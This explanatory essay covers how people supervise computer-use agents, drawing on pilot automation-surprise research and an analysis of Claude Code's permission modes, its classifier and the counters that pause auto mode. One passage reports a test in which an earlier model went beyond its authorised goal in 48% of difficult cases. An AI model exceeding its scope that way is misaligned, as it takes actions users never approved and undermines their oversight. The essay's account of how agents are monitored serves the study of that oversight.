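# Why users fail to foresee what their delegated agents will do

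## What is a computer-use agent, and how does a person supervise one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software over many steps. It works in a browser, on a desktop, among files or at a command line, doing what a person would otherwise do by hand, such as filling in a form, updating a customer record, or changing a program and running its tests. The person who set the task often does something else in the meantime, and sometimes returns to find that the agent has done something unexpected. This problem predates computer-use agents, and engineers and psychologists have studied how people supervise automatic machinery since the 1970s.

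An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in what its mistakes can do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake in a conversation often remains text. In live software, the same mistake can delete a file or transfer money.

### The loop

An agent is built around a language model running in a loop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent infers a next step, invokes something that can carry it out, observes the result, and uses that observation to infer the following step.

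In an invented example, Ana wants to visit a science museum with her family and types "tickets for Saturday morning, two adults and two children, no more than 60 euros." The agent opens the museum's website and takes a screenshot. The model finds a calendar in the image and outputs a click at Saturday's position. The software around the model performs the click and takes another screenshot, which shows time slots. The model outputs a click on ten o'clock. The next screen lists ticket types, and the one after it has a form for names. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message or a question for Ana, or until the agent reaches its step limit.

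Chen and colleagues write the same thing as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), which gives the probability of each action aₜ at step t, given everything to the right of the bar. Here g is the goal (the tickets), c is the constraints (Saturday morning, 60 euros), oₜ is whatever the agent can read at step t, and hₜ is its internal state, which includes what it has kept from earlier steps. Two runs of the same task can differ because the policy assigns probabilities to actions.

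An agent observes only part of its situation. It may read screenshots, the underlying structure of a web page, the output of tools, or some mixture, and all of these can be incomplete or out of date. The last ten o'clock slot may sell between the screenshot and the click, or a login window may appear that no earlier screen hinted at. Text on a page may also come from someone who wants to mislead the agent, and the agent receives it in the same stream as everything else. A small action can have a large effect, as when one click on a checkbox signs Ana up for an annual membership. Agents that issue commands instead of clicks do more with each step, and Chen and colleagues note that this often makes the work easier to log but each error more damaging.

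Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a system of four parts: the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the software around the model that determines which actions are available, what the model sees of the screen and its own history, when the loop ends, and whether some actions have to wait for approval. Changing the harness can change what the agent does even if the model stays the same. So Ana may have chatted with a model for a year and still have little idea how it will behave in a browser that has her credit card saved.

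### How capable and how common agents are

Agents have improved quickly on OSWorld, a test in which they carry out tasks on a real desktop. Zhu and Cai report that in the original study, the best agent completed under 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on a revised version of the test, and the top system had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

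*OSWorld 2.0*, a successor with longer tasks, is harder. Steel.dev's page on it gives a reimbursement claim and an application for a visa document as examples. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores give credit for partly finished work. For Claude Fable 5.1, Steel.dev lists 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring, in a run that used modified tasks and grading. That gap matters to anyone who has to check an agent's work, because much of the work is nearly right.

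Use has grown even faster than the scores. OpenAI's agent Codex began as a tool for programmers. At the start of June 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In July the company launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks, and the two products together passed 10 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). At the end of September the figure, which covers only OpenAI's products, was over 35 million, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

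People are also handing over bigger pieces of work, and some run several agents at once, which makes each task hard to watch closely. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed Codex usage data from the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that the researchers estimated would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year.

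### Supervisory control

Engineers called work like Ana's "supervisory control" long before language models existed. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while an automated system performs the actions. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control.

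In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's job into six tasks: planning, teaching the machine by giving it commands, monitoring the execution, discovering when the machine fails or finishes, intervening by taking over or reprogramming, and learning from the experience. His diagrams show two computers. One communicates with the person and the other does the work, often at a distance, with a delay or a narrow channel between the two. Ana's chat window and the browser her agent operates match these two computers well. Most of what she knows about the browser comes through the chat window.

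In a path-planning experiment, people marked points that the path should go through and a computer filled in the rest. Sheridan remarked that a person reviewing the computer's choice might find something surprising and foolish, or find that it had ignored a constraint the person expected it to respect. Aviation researchers later called such an event an automation surprise.

A computer can be given more or less freedom to act without a person. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, ranks the possibilities on a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help, and at the highest, it decides everything and ignores the human. Agents operate at the levels in between. At one of these, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the next level up, it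 gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and higher still, it informs the person only if asked.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the ladder separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Ana's agent might search for dates by itself but still need her approval to pay. They also argued that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. Ana no longer compares ticket prices. She writes an instruction and later checks the result, and she may be worse at that than at buying tickets.

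### Four points at which the user can oversee the agent

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep coding agents under control. They found four forms of oversight: setting up controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. This division partly reflects the interview questions, which covered the time before, during and after a task, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The four forms are still useful for describing oversight, and they also apply to Ana.

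Before the task starts, the user can give instructions and set limits. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another constantly improved a file of standing instructions, and a third mostly used the default settings. One of the most important settings is the permission mode, which determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Ana might choose a mode in which the agent browses freely but asks before it spends money, or she might leave the default in place.

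Many agents then show a plan, a list of the steps they intend to take, before they act. Ana's agent lists five steps: open the museum's site, choose Saturday at ten, select tickets, enter details, and check out. She approves the plan, taking "check out" to mean going as far as the payment page, but the agent may go on to pay. The developers put real effort into planning, drafting plans back and forth with the agent and cutting tasks into small pieces so that less could go wrong in each. At the end, several relied on the plan again instead of checking what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. But in the basic loop, the model chooses each action based on what it has just observed, and nothing forces it to follow the plan.

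A user can supervise an agent by watching its trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that it shows during and after its work. Ana could follow the trace line by line, or she could wait for a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it, such as "Submit payment of 54 euros?" Users attend less to these prompts as they accumulate, which researchers call approval fatigue. The developers in the interviews rarely watched in real time. They glanced at the trace, or they suspected trouble when a run took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers' tasks were small and quick. If so, the same habit may work badly on a task of several hours. Correcting an agent halfway did not work well, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start over.

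The last step is reviewing the result, which the developers talked about more than anything else. They compared the changed code with the old code and ran tests. In serious projects some read every line, while one was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a throwaway prototype. A programmer can usually discard a bad change before anyone uses it. Ana can review her confirmation email, which lists a date, a price and four names, in a minute, but by then she has already paid the museum.

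None of these interfaces has a button for learning, the last task on Sheridan's list. Users learn in their heads between tasks, and their predictions depend on what they learn.

### What it means to foresee an agent's behaviour

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Nobody can observe mental models directly. Sheridan, in *Automation*, called the art of inferring them "still very primitive" and added that some might say it can't be done. Researchers can, however, ask people to predict what a system will do and compare their predictions with what happens.

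His 1984 report makes that comparison by separating how definite a person's expectations are from how well they match reality. He called the first "knowledge" and the second "calibration". Suppose Ana's agent can end in four ways: it waits with tickets in the basket, it waits at the payment page, it pays, or it gives up. A person with no idea which will happen has an uncertainty of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Ana is certain that it will wait with the tickets in the basket, so her uncertainty is zero, and by this definition she has the full 2 bits of knowledge even if she is wrong.

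One of Sheridan's measures of calibration is the relative entropy Σ q log(q/p), where p is the probability a person gives to each outcome and q is the true probability. Suppose the agent pays in one run out of four and waits with the basket in the other three. If Ana had given payment a 5% chance and waiting 95%, her miscalibration would be about 0.32 bits. But she gave payment no chance, which makes the measure infinite. Sheridan thought this made sense, because someone who reasons strictly by the rules of probability can never come to believe in something they initially ruled out. Real people can, and one unwanted charge will change Ana's mind. But she won't have set a limit or written an instruction for a case she never considered.

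Foreseeing what an agent will do means predicting at least its next action, the effect of that action, and where the agent will stop. A person can be good at one of these and poor at another. Ana may well guess that the agent will choose a time after it chooses a date. But she may see that it is about to press "Continue" and not know that on this site the button also creates an account in her name. Her instruction also did not include a stopping point, unlike the instruction for one of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks on Steel.dev's page, in which the agent has to select a suite at a Paris hotel and stop before the point where the user enters personal information.

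When an agent stops can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, without the safeguards used in its products. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goal in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A user who learned what to expect from one of these models would have the wrong expectations of the other.

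Failing to foresee an action is different from failing to notice it. Ana foresees an action if she expects it before it happens, or at least counts it as a real possibility. To notice it, she only has to recognise that something is off when the evidence is in front of her. She can do either without the other. She may know that agents sometimes accept a newsletter and still overlook the ticked box in the trace. Or she may not expect the payment at all, but notice it within seconds because her phone buzzes.

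A permission prompt shows the agent's next action before the agent takes it, so a user who reads the prompt does not need to have predicted that action. The user still has to predict the action's effect, which the prompt may not describe.

Many experiments on people who supervise agents plant an error and count how many participants report it. This measures how well people notice errors, which is different from foreseeing them. A participant may catch an error they hadn't expected, or miss one they might have predicted if asked beforehand. To measure foresight, a researcher has to stop the agent before it acts and ask the person what it will do.

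## What did research on pilots find about automation surprises?

In the 1980s, airlines bought jets whose computers could fly almost an entire route, and pilots soon described flights on which the aircraft did something they had not foreseen. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines that flew one such jet, the Boeing 757. "Glass cockpit" refers to the screens that had replaced most of the dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload, errors and ability to manage a flight. Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment worked as advertised and was highly reliable, but demanded more planning, more choosing between options and more monitoring.

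Wiener also asked pilots how far they agreed with a list of statements. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993) report these figures in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, where they also note that the three questions Wiener heard most often in glass cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These ratings show that surprises were common, but not what triggered them. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, investigated the triggers.

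### What surprised the pilots

The researchers studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can control the aircraft's path from takeoff to landing. A pilot can type a route into a keyboard unit, with altitudes and speeds along the way, and engage a mode that follows it. Or the pilot can turn a knob on a panel to set a single target, such as a heading, and engage a mode that pursues only that target. The main flight display shows the active modes as short codes.

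Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that they did not understand all of it. Pilots who had problems to report may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high. The incidents the pilots described are more useful than the percentages. Sarter and Woods sorted these by theme and left out anything that only one pilot mentioned.

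| What the reports concerned | Number of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Modes for programmed climbs, descents and approaches | 63 |
| Entries that the keyboard unit rejected | 54 |
| Mode changes that the pilot did not command | 28 |
| Rarely used features | 14 |
| Steering cues that seemed wrong or abrupt | 11 |
| Losing track of the target the system was pursuing | 10 |
| Too many methods for one task | 10 |
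| Entries that did not carry over to related pages | 9 |
| Partial failures | 3 |

In one incident that involved no malfunction, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so, but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft later flew past the point where its descent should have begun, while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

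Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 during 15 simulator sessions. They picked up the standard procedures quickly, but in later sessions their mistakes and questions mostly concerned how the parts of the system worked together. Their training covered this mainly through recipes for particular tasks.

### An hour in the simulator

Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown airliners with glass cockpits, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were just finishing their training. An instructor played the copilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded what each pilot did. In quiet moments the pilots answered questions, including what they expected the mode display to show next, so the experiment measured their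 foresight as well as what they noticed.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 showed gaps in what they knew or did on each of seven less ordinary tasks. One of these tasks was to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is still pushing the engines towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described a procedure that left it connected. The other four disconnected it immediately, though one of them did not know what would have happened otherwise. A few of the pilots who got it wrong could later explain how the throttle worked. Psychologists call this "inert knowledge", because the person has it but fails to use it when it matters.

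The pilots also struggled to predict what the display would show. Five named both of the important mode indications that would appear during the takeoff run, twelve named one, and three named none. Only three knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's radio beams, which a pilot may need to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Seven knew none of them, and seven more gave a mix of correct and incorrect methods.

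Some of the pilots had been unaware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one of them said afterwards. In Sheridan's terms, their expectations were definite but poorly calibrated. The researchers had designed the flight to expose weak spots, so its failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary flights. But they show that a pilot can fly a system competently for 1,000 hours without being able to predict what it will do in unusual situations.

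### How a surprise develops

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on these and later studies to explain how surprises arise. The potential for surprise is greatest when a system acts without having just been given a command, its user has gaps in their mental model of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Automation surprises start with the number of autoflight modes. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes Boeing researchers who said a typical airliner had about 25 by 2004. Each mode governs thrust, direction, or climb and descent, so the aircraft's behaviour depends on the combination of modes in use.

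Some of these modes change without a command. The system may switch modes when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or approaches an unsafe speed. If a pilot has ordered too steep a climb, the 737-300 stops following the ordered rate and switches to a mode that protects its speed. The climb rate can then change sharply without any action by the pilot.

The display shows the name of the new mode, but the pilot has to remember what that mode does, which target it pursues and how it interacts with the others. A pilot who expects no change may not even look. The pilot's understanding of the flight then no longer matches what the system is set to do. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover this from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

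In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after a sequence of this kind. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target altitude and automatically entered a mode for levelling off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which in that mode also triggered "open descent", a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

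Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the skill pilots need to know which mode the system is in and what it will do next as a result. They included anticipation because nobody can watch the mode codes for a whole flight. Barshi's *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) compares the job to supervising a coffee maker through the night. To get any sleep, you would have to know the order of its states and set an alarm just before each change. Pilots likewise have to predict a mode change to know when to look for it, so the display helps them least with the changes they don't expect.

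### What pilots miss on the mode display

Manufacturers tried to make mode changes more noticeable by briefly displaying a green box around the new mode's code. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing's researchers found pilots still missed 30 to 40% of these highlighted changes. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display showed every change in the normal way.

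Similar cases have occurred on real flights. In December 2007, a Boeing 737-700 hit another aircraft's wake while turning to a new heading, and its steering cues switched to a mode that no longer followed that heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when the plane was about 70 degrees off course.

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). The pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode codes. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes. In other cases, they saw a code but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A brighter box might help pilots notice a code, but it would not help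 them understand it.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review of this research, describes how pilots in automated cockpits have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking particular indications that the system is doing what they expect. This works well unless the system also does something they don't expect. On some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. Pilots often don't check for the deletion because they don't expect it.

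### Doing the wrong thing and failing to act

Pilots who are mistaken about which mode is active can make an input that has an effect they didn't intend, which psychologists call an error of commission. In January 1992, the crew of an A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a gentle descent of about three degrees. But in the active mode, their entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

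Early research on mode errors dealt mostly with devices such as word processors, which respond only when someone uses them, so users made mistakes by doing something wrong (errors of commission). An autopilot can run for hours on its own, so a pilot can also make a mistake by failing to act when action is needed (an error of omission). Olson reports that automation has reduced errors of commission and increased errors of omission.

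Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, used 245 incident reports that pilots had filed with a confidential US reporting system to test whether omissions make up a larger share of errors on highly automated aircraft. They made up 42% of errors on those aircraft and 47% on conventional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pilots caught 24% of their own omissions and 18% of their commissions, again without a significant difference, although Alexander had expected them to rarely catch omissions because failing to act leaves no result to check. Air traffic controllers caught more than half of both.

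How crews caught errors fits the original idea somewhat better. Among the errors crews caught themselves, routine checks revealed half of the omissions but only 29% of the commissions. Crews more often noticed a commission from its outcome. These differences could also be due to chance, and incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed, which may well include many omissions.

Alexander's data concern things that pilots forgot to do. A supervisor also has to notice when the automation fails to do something, and the simulator experiment offers better evidence on this. During the final descent, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down, and the symbols that depend on it vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

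### The crash at Nagoya

The accident that drew the most attention to these problems happened at Nagoya, Japan, on 24 April 1994. The copilot of an Airbus A300-600 was flying the approach when he accidentally engaged the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The pilots wanted to continue the landing. Olson describes the struggle that followed.

The pilots tried to lower the nose by pushing on the controls, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot was commanding a climb using the pitch trim, which tilts the larger surface that the elevators are attached to. On most aircraft, pushing hard enough disconnects the autopilot, but on this version of the A300, pushing did not override it in this mode. The harder the crew pushed, the more the two surfaces worked against each other. The aircraft eventually pitched up until nearly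 vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

The cockpit recording, which Japanese investigators published in 1996, shows that the captain noticed the mode. He pointed out that the copilot had triggered the go lever and told him to disengage it. But the crew did not work out that the trim was causing their difficulty or how to stop it. They knew the name of the mode but not what the aircraft was doing because of it, which is the part of mode awareness that would have helped them.

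A pilot caused the mode change at Nagoya, so it was not a pure case of an uncommanded change. For the crew, the difference was small, because nobody had meant to change the mode and so nobody had prepared for what came next.

### The argument about complacency

One explanation for such lapses is that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they check it too rarely. Another is that they lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening around them. Wiener reported that many pilots worried about complacency. The best-known evidence of complacency is a laboratory experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993. People worked on several flight-like tasks while an automated system handled another, and they caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

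Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms like "complacency" often rename the outcome without explaining it. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that he missed a mode change, then saying he missed it because he was complacent adds nothing, and no observation could disprove it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had already pointed out that one can't accuse people of checking too rarely without knowing how often they should check. According to Rosenkrans, US guidance suggests highlighting a mode change for about ten seconds. A pilot who looks at the mode codes every 15 seconds, which is hardly negligent for someone who is also flying an approach, will miss the highlight a third of the time. That miss rate is within Boeing's range of 30 to 40%. The new code remains after the highlight disappears, but by then only a pilot who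 remembers the old code can tell that it has changed.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust in 2008. They argued that situation awareness is supported by a large body of research and that researchers can measure it separately from performance, by comparing what people believe about a situation with the truth. The two can differ because a pilot may misunderstand a situation and get lucky, or understand it and still make a mistake. They also argued that distinguishing the three concepts is useful because poor awareness, excessive workload and misplaced trust need different remedies.

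In 1993, Sarter and Woods had already described a problem with such measurements. One common method is to freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask the pilot about the situation. But the pilot learns from the question what is relevant, so the answer shows what the pilot can recall with a hint that wouldn't be available in flight. Sarter and Woods regarded "situation awareness" as a label for several processes, such as directing attention and keeping track of what has influenced the system, and thought it more useful to study those.

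*Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) used survey reports from pilots to compare two accounts of surprise. The first attributes surprise to an individual's failure to monitor properly. In the second, people continually interpret what a complex system is doing and are sometimes surprised to find that their interpretation no longer fits. The pilots' reports fitted the second account well.

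Dekker and Hollnagel seem right about accident reports, where nobody measured the pilot's state of mind beforehand. Their objection is weaker against experiments like the one from 1993, which changed the system's reliability and observed a change in what people caught. The choice of explanation also affects what airlines do. Rosenkrans reports that a US airline association recommended that pilots deliberately scan the mode codes. But Woods and Sarter found that telling pilots to look harder generally doesn't work, and they wanted displays that show what the system will do next and when.

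### How often surprises happen, and what experience changes

De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation Surprise* (2017). The pilots experienced about three surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed cases put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours. The results include only surprises that pilots noticed and remembered.

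The earlier studies also found that experience helps. In Sarter and Woods's questionnaire, 72% of pilots new to glass cockpits said the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% of those who had flown another glass cockpit before. In their simulator, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode that would pursue a new target they had entered. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so. But the experienced pilots did clearly better on only three of the tasks. Five of these pilots still engaged the approach mode without first lowering the altitude set on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

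In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' understanding directly and found no benefit from experience. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a working system had surprised a crew, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. Each pilot received three of the five scenarios.

In the easiest case to explain, an aircraft turns too sharply towards the radio beam that leads to the runway and flies through it. A person flying by hand would overshoot for the same reason, so pilots could work it out from their own flying, and 83% gave only correct explanations. In the hardest case, the crew programs a descent properly but the aircraft misses its altitude limits because of calculations that the cockpit does not show. Only 21% of pilots explained this correctly.

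The captains in this sample averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, and the first officers about 2,100. Neither these hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted how well the pilot explained the scenarios. The results make sense if experience mostly teaches pilots which situations to expect and how to avoid trouble, and much less about why the system behaves as it does. Sarter and Woods suggest one reason is that pilots can get by with a few familiar methods, and when a display gives poor feedback, even a surprise may not reveal what they misunderstood.

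### Five predictions

The research on pilots suggests five predictions about any automation that a person supervises, including computer-use agents.

1. Surprises cluster at changes that the supervisor did not command. Such changes need not cause most surprises, and in the 737-300 questionnaire they accounted for only about one report in seven. The prediction is that each uncommanded change is more likely to surprise someone than a change they ordered, because nothing they did tells them to look.

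2. Showing the current state without the next action helps little. The supervisor still has to work out the consequences from a mental model that may be wrong, as the crew at Nagoya had to. A display that shows the next action should improve people's predictions more than a brighter label for the current state.

3. Monitoring weakens as reliability rises. The support for this comes more from the laboratory than from the cockpit, and it holds whether one calls the behaviour complacency or a sensible use of limited attention. A very reliable system makes fewer errors in total, but its supervisor should miss a larger share of them.

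4. People notice missing actions less often than wrong ones. A wrong action leaves something to see, while a missing one is visible only to someone who checks for it. This is plausible but poorly tested in aviation, where Alexander's incident reports gave it little support. If it holds for agents, Ana is more likely to spot a ticket for the wrong day than a family discount that the agent never applied.

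5. Experience narrows the gap between what people expect and what the system does, without closing it. It should help most in situations that recur and give clear feedback, and least where the reason for an action stays hidden. It should also help less when the system itself changes. Three slightly different versions of the 737-300's software were in use during Sarter and Woods's survey, and entries that worked in one version failed in another.

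## When do an agent's modes make it unpredictable to its user?

Researchers learned about most cockpit surprises after the fact, from pilots' reports and accident investigations. In the 1990s Asaf Degani, then at San Jose State University, looked for a way to predict surprises from a device's design. He described the device as a state machine, a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. He then checked whether a user could work out the current state from what the device shows.

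Ordinary gadgets can be unpredictable when they don't show their mode. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control. You press the "VCR" button and start a film. The phone rings, you press "mute", and nothing happens, because "mute" only works after you have pressed "TV". The remote has no display, so you can only know its mode by remembering which mode button you pressed last.

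### Running two state machines together

Degani later developed the idea into a formal method with the computer scientist Michael Heymann. The method treats the user's mental model as a second, usually simpler, state machine and compares it with the machine's own. In simplified notation, an event e moves the machine from state x to state δ(x, e) and the user's belief from y to η(y, e). If the user doesn't notice the event, or doesn't know it changes anything, y stays the same. The analyst starts from a pair (x, y) in which the user is right, follows every possible sequence of events, and lists each pair that can arise.

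The analyst also has to decide which differences matter to the user. A driver doesn't need to know how a cruise control calculates the throttle setting, but does need to know whether the driver or the car is controlling the speed. The method then looks for three kinds of pair:

- In an **error state**, the machine is in one state and the user believes it is in another, and the difference matters.
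- In a **blocking state**, the machine can make a change that the user's model does not include. If the change happens, the user's belief stays where it was, and an error state usually follows.
- In an **augmenting state**, the user's model includes a change that the machine cannot make. The viewer who presses "mute" in VCR mode is in this position.

A user's model can be much simpler than the machine and still avoid all three. It can safely treat two machine states as one if the difference between them doesn't matter to the user now and no later sequence of events would make it matter. Problems arise when only the second condition fails, because the two states then seem identical to the user until a later event exposes the difference.

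### The cruise control that came back

One rainy night, Degani was driving in slow traffic and set his cruise control to 40 mph. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the gas pedal to drive at 60 mph. About ten miles later he took his exit, which ran downhill and then uphill to a curve at a busy intersection. He lifted his foot and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control cut in and the car sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

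Andre and Degani describe the cruise control system as having five levels. At level 1 it is off, and at level 2 it is on but has no stored speed. At level 3 it has a stored speed but is not engaged, usually because the driver has braked. At level 4 it is engaged but the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal, and at level 5 it controls the car's speed.

| Event | Machine | Driver's belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
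| Driver sets the speed at 40 mph | Level 5: holds 40 mph | The car controls the speed |
| Driver presses the gas pedal | Level 4: engaged, overridden | I control the speed for now |
| Ten miles pass and the driver forgets | Level 4: engaged, overridden | I control the speed (blocking state) |
| Driver lifts his foot and the speed falls to 40 mph | Level 5: holds 40 mph | I control the speed (error state) |

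The driver controls the speed at both level 2 and level 4, so for most of the drive the difference between them has no effect. But when the speed falls to 40 mph, a car at level 4 returns to level 5, while a car at level 2 keeps slowing. That return is the only transition in the system that happens without the driver pressing or moving something.

Even a driver who understood cruise controls perfectly could not have read the current level from the controls, because the switches are in the same position at both levels and the car had no light to tell them apart. Andre and Degani call the system "non-deterministic" for this reason, although the machinery is predictable. They assume that the driver remembers nothing about earlier events. This is stricter than real life, but they think a display should make remembering unnecessary. This case seems to support them, since a driver could easily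 forget the level over ten uneventful miles.

### Claude Code's permission modes

The same analysis applies to part of a modern agent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the six permission modes of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, except for routine ones such as editing files in the working folder.

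| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Read files in the working folder, and a few other actions that need no approval |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands, such as moving and deleting |
| Plan | Read files and explore, but not edit until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Almost anything the classifier doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Read files and take pre-approved actions; Claude Code refuses the rest |
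| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no classifier |

In a terminal, the user changes modes by pressing Shift+Tab, and a status bar shows the current mode, which is more than Degani's car offered. But the same key press has a different effect in each mode. Pressing it in auto switches to Manual. If the user has enabled both auto and bypass, bypass comes just before auto in the cycle, so someone returning to auto without looking can stop one press early and end up in bypass, the mode with the fewest checks.

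Other mode changes happen without a key press. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Approving the action in the prompt both permits that command and resumes auto mode. A user who took the prompt as a return to Manual would expect another prompt before the next risky command, and might not get one. At Bangalore, the pilot also triggered a mode change by selecting a lower altitude.

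The pause depends on two counters. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, while the session total keeps rising until it reaches 20. The first can be 0, 1 or 2, and the second can be anything from 0 to 19 but never below the first, so the single label "auto mode on" covers 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 combinations. A user only needs to know that the next block may stop the work. Claude Code usually shows a notification for each block, so an attentive user could keep count. A user who chose auto mode to go to lunch could not, and may come back to a task that has been waiting for an hour.

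Entering auto mode also changes which of the user's own rules apply. Users can write rules that allow certain commands in advance, but Claude Code suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule allowing any Python command, until the session leaves auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that such rules would let commands skip the classifier. The suspension is sensible, but a user who switches to auto mode for fewer interruptions may find that it blocks a command that ran freely in Manual. Claude Code doesn't change the settings file, so the file looks the same in both modes, like the switches in Degani's car.

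Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that allow almost as much.

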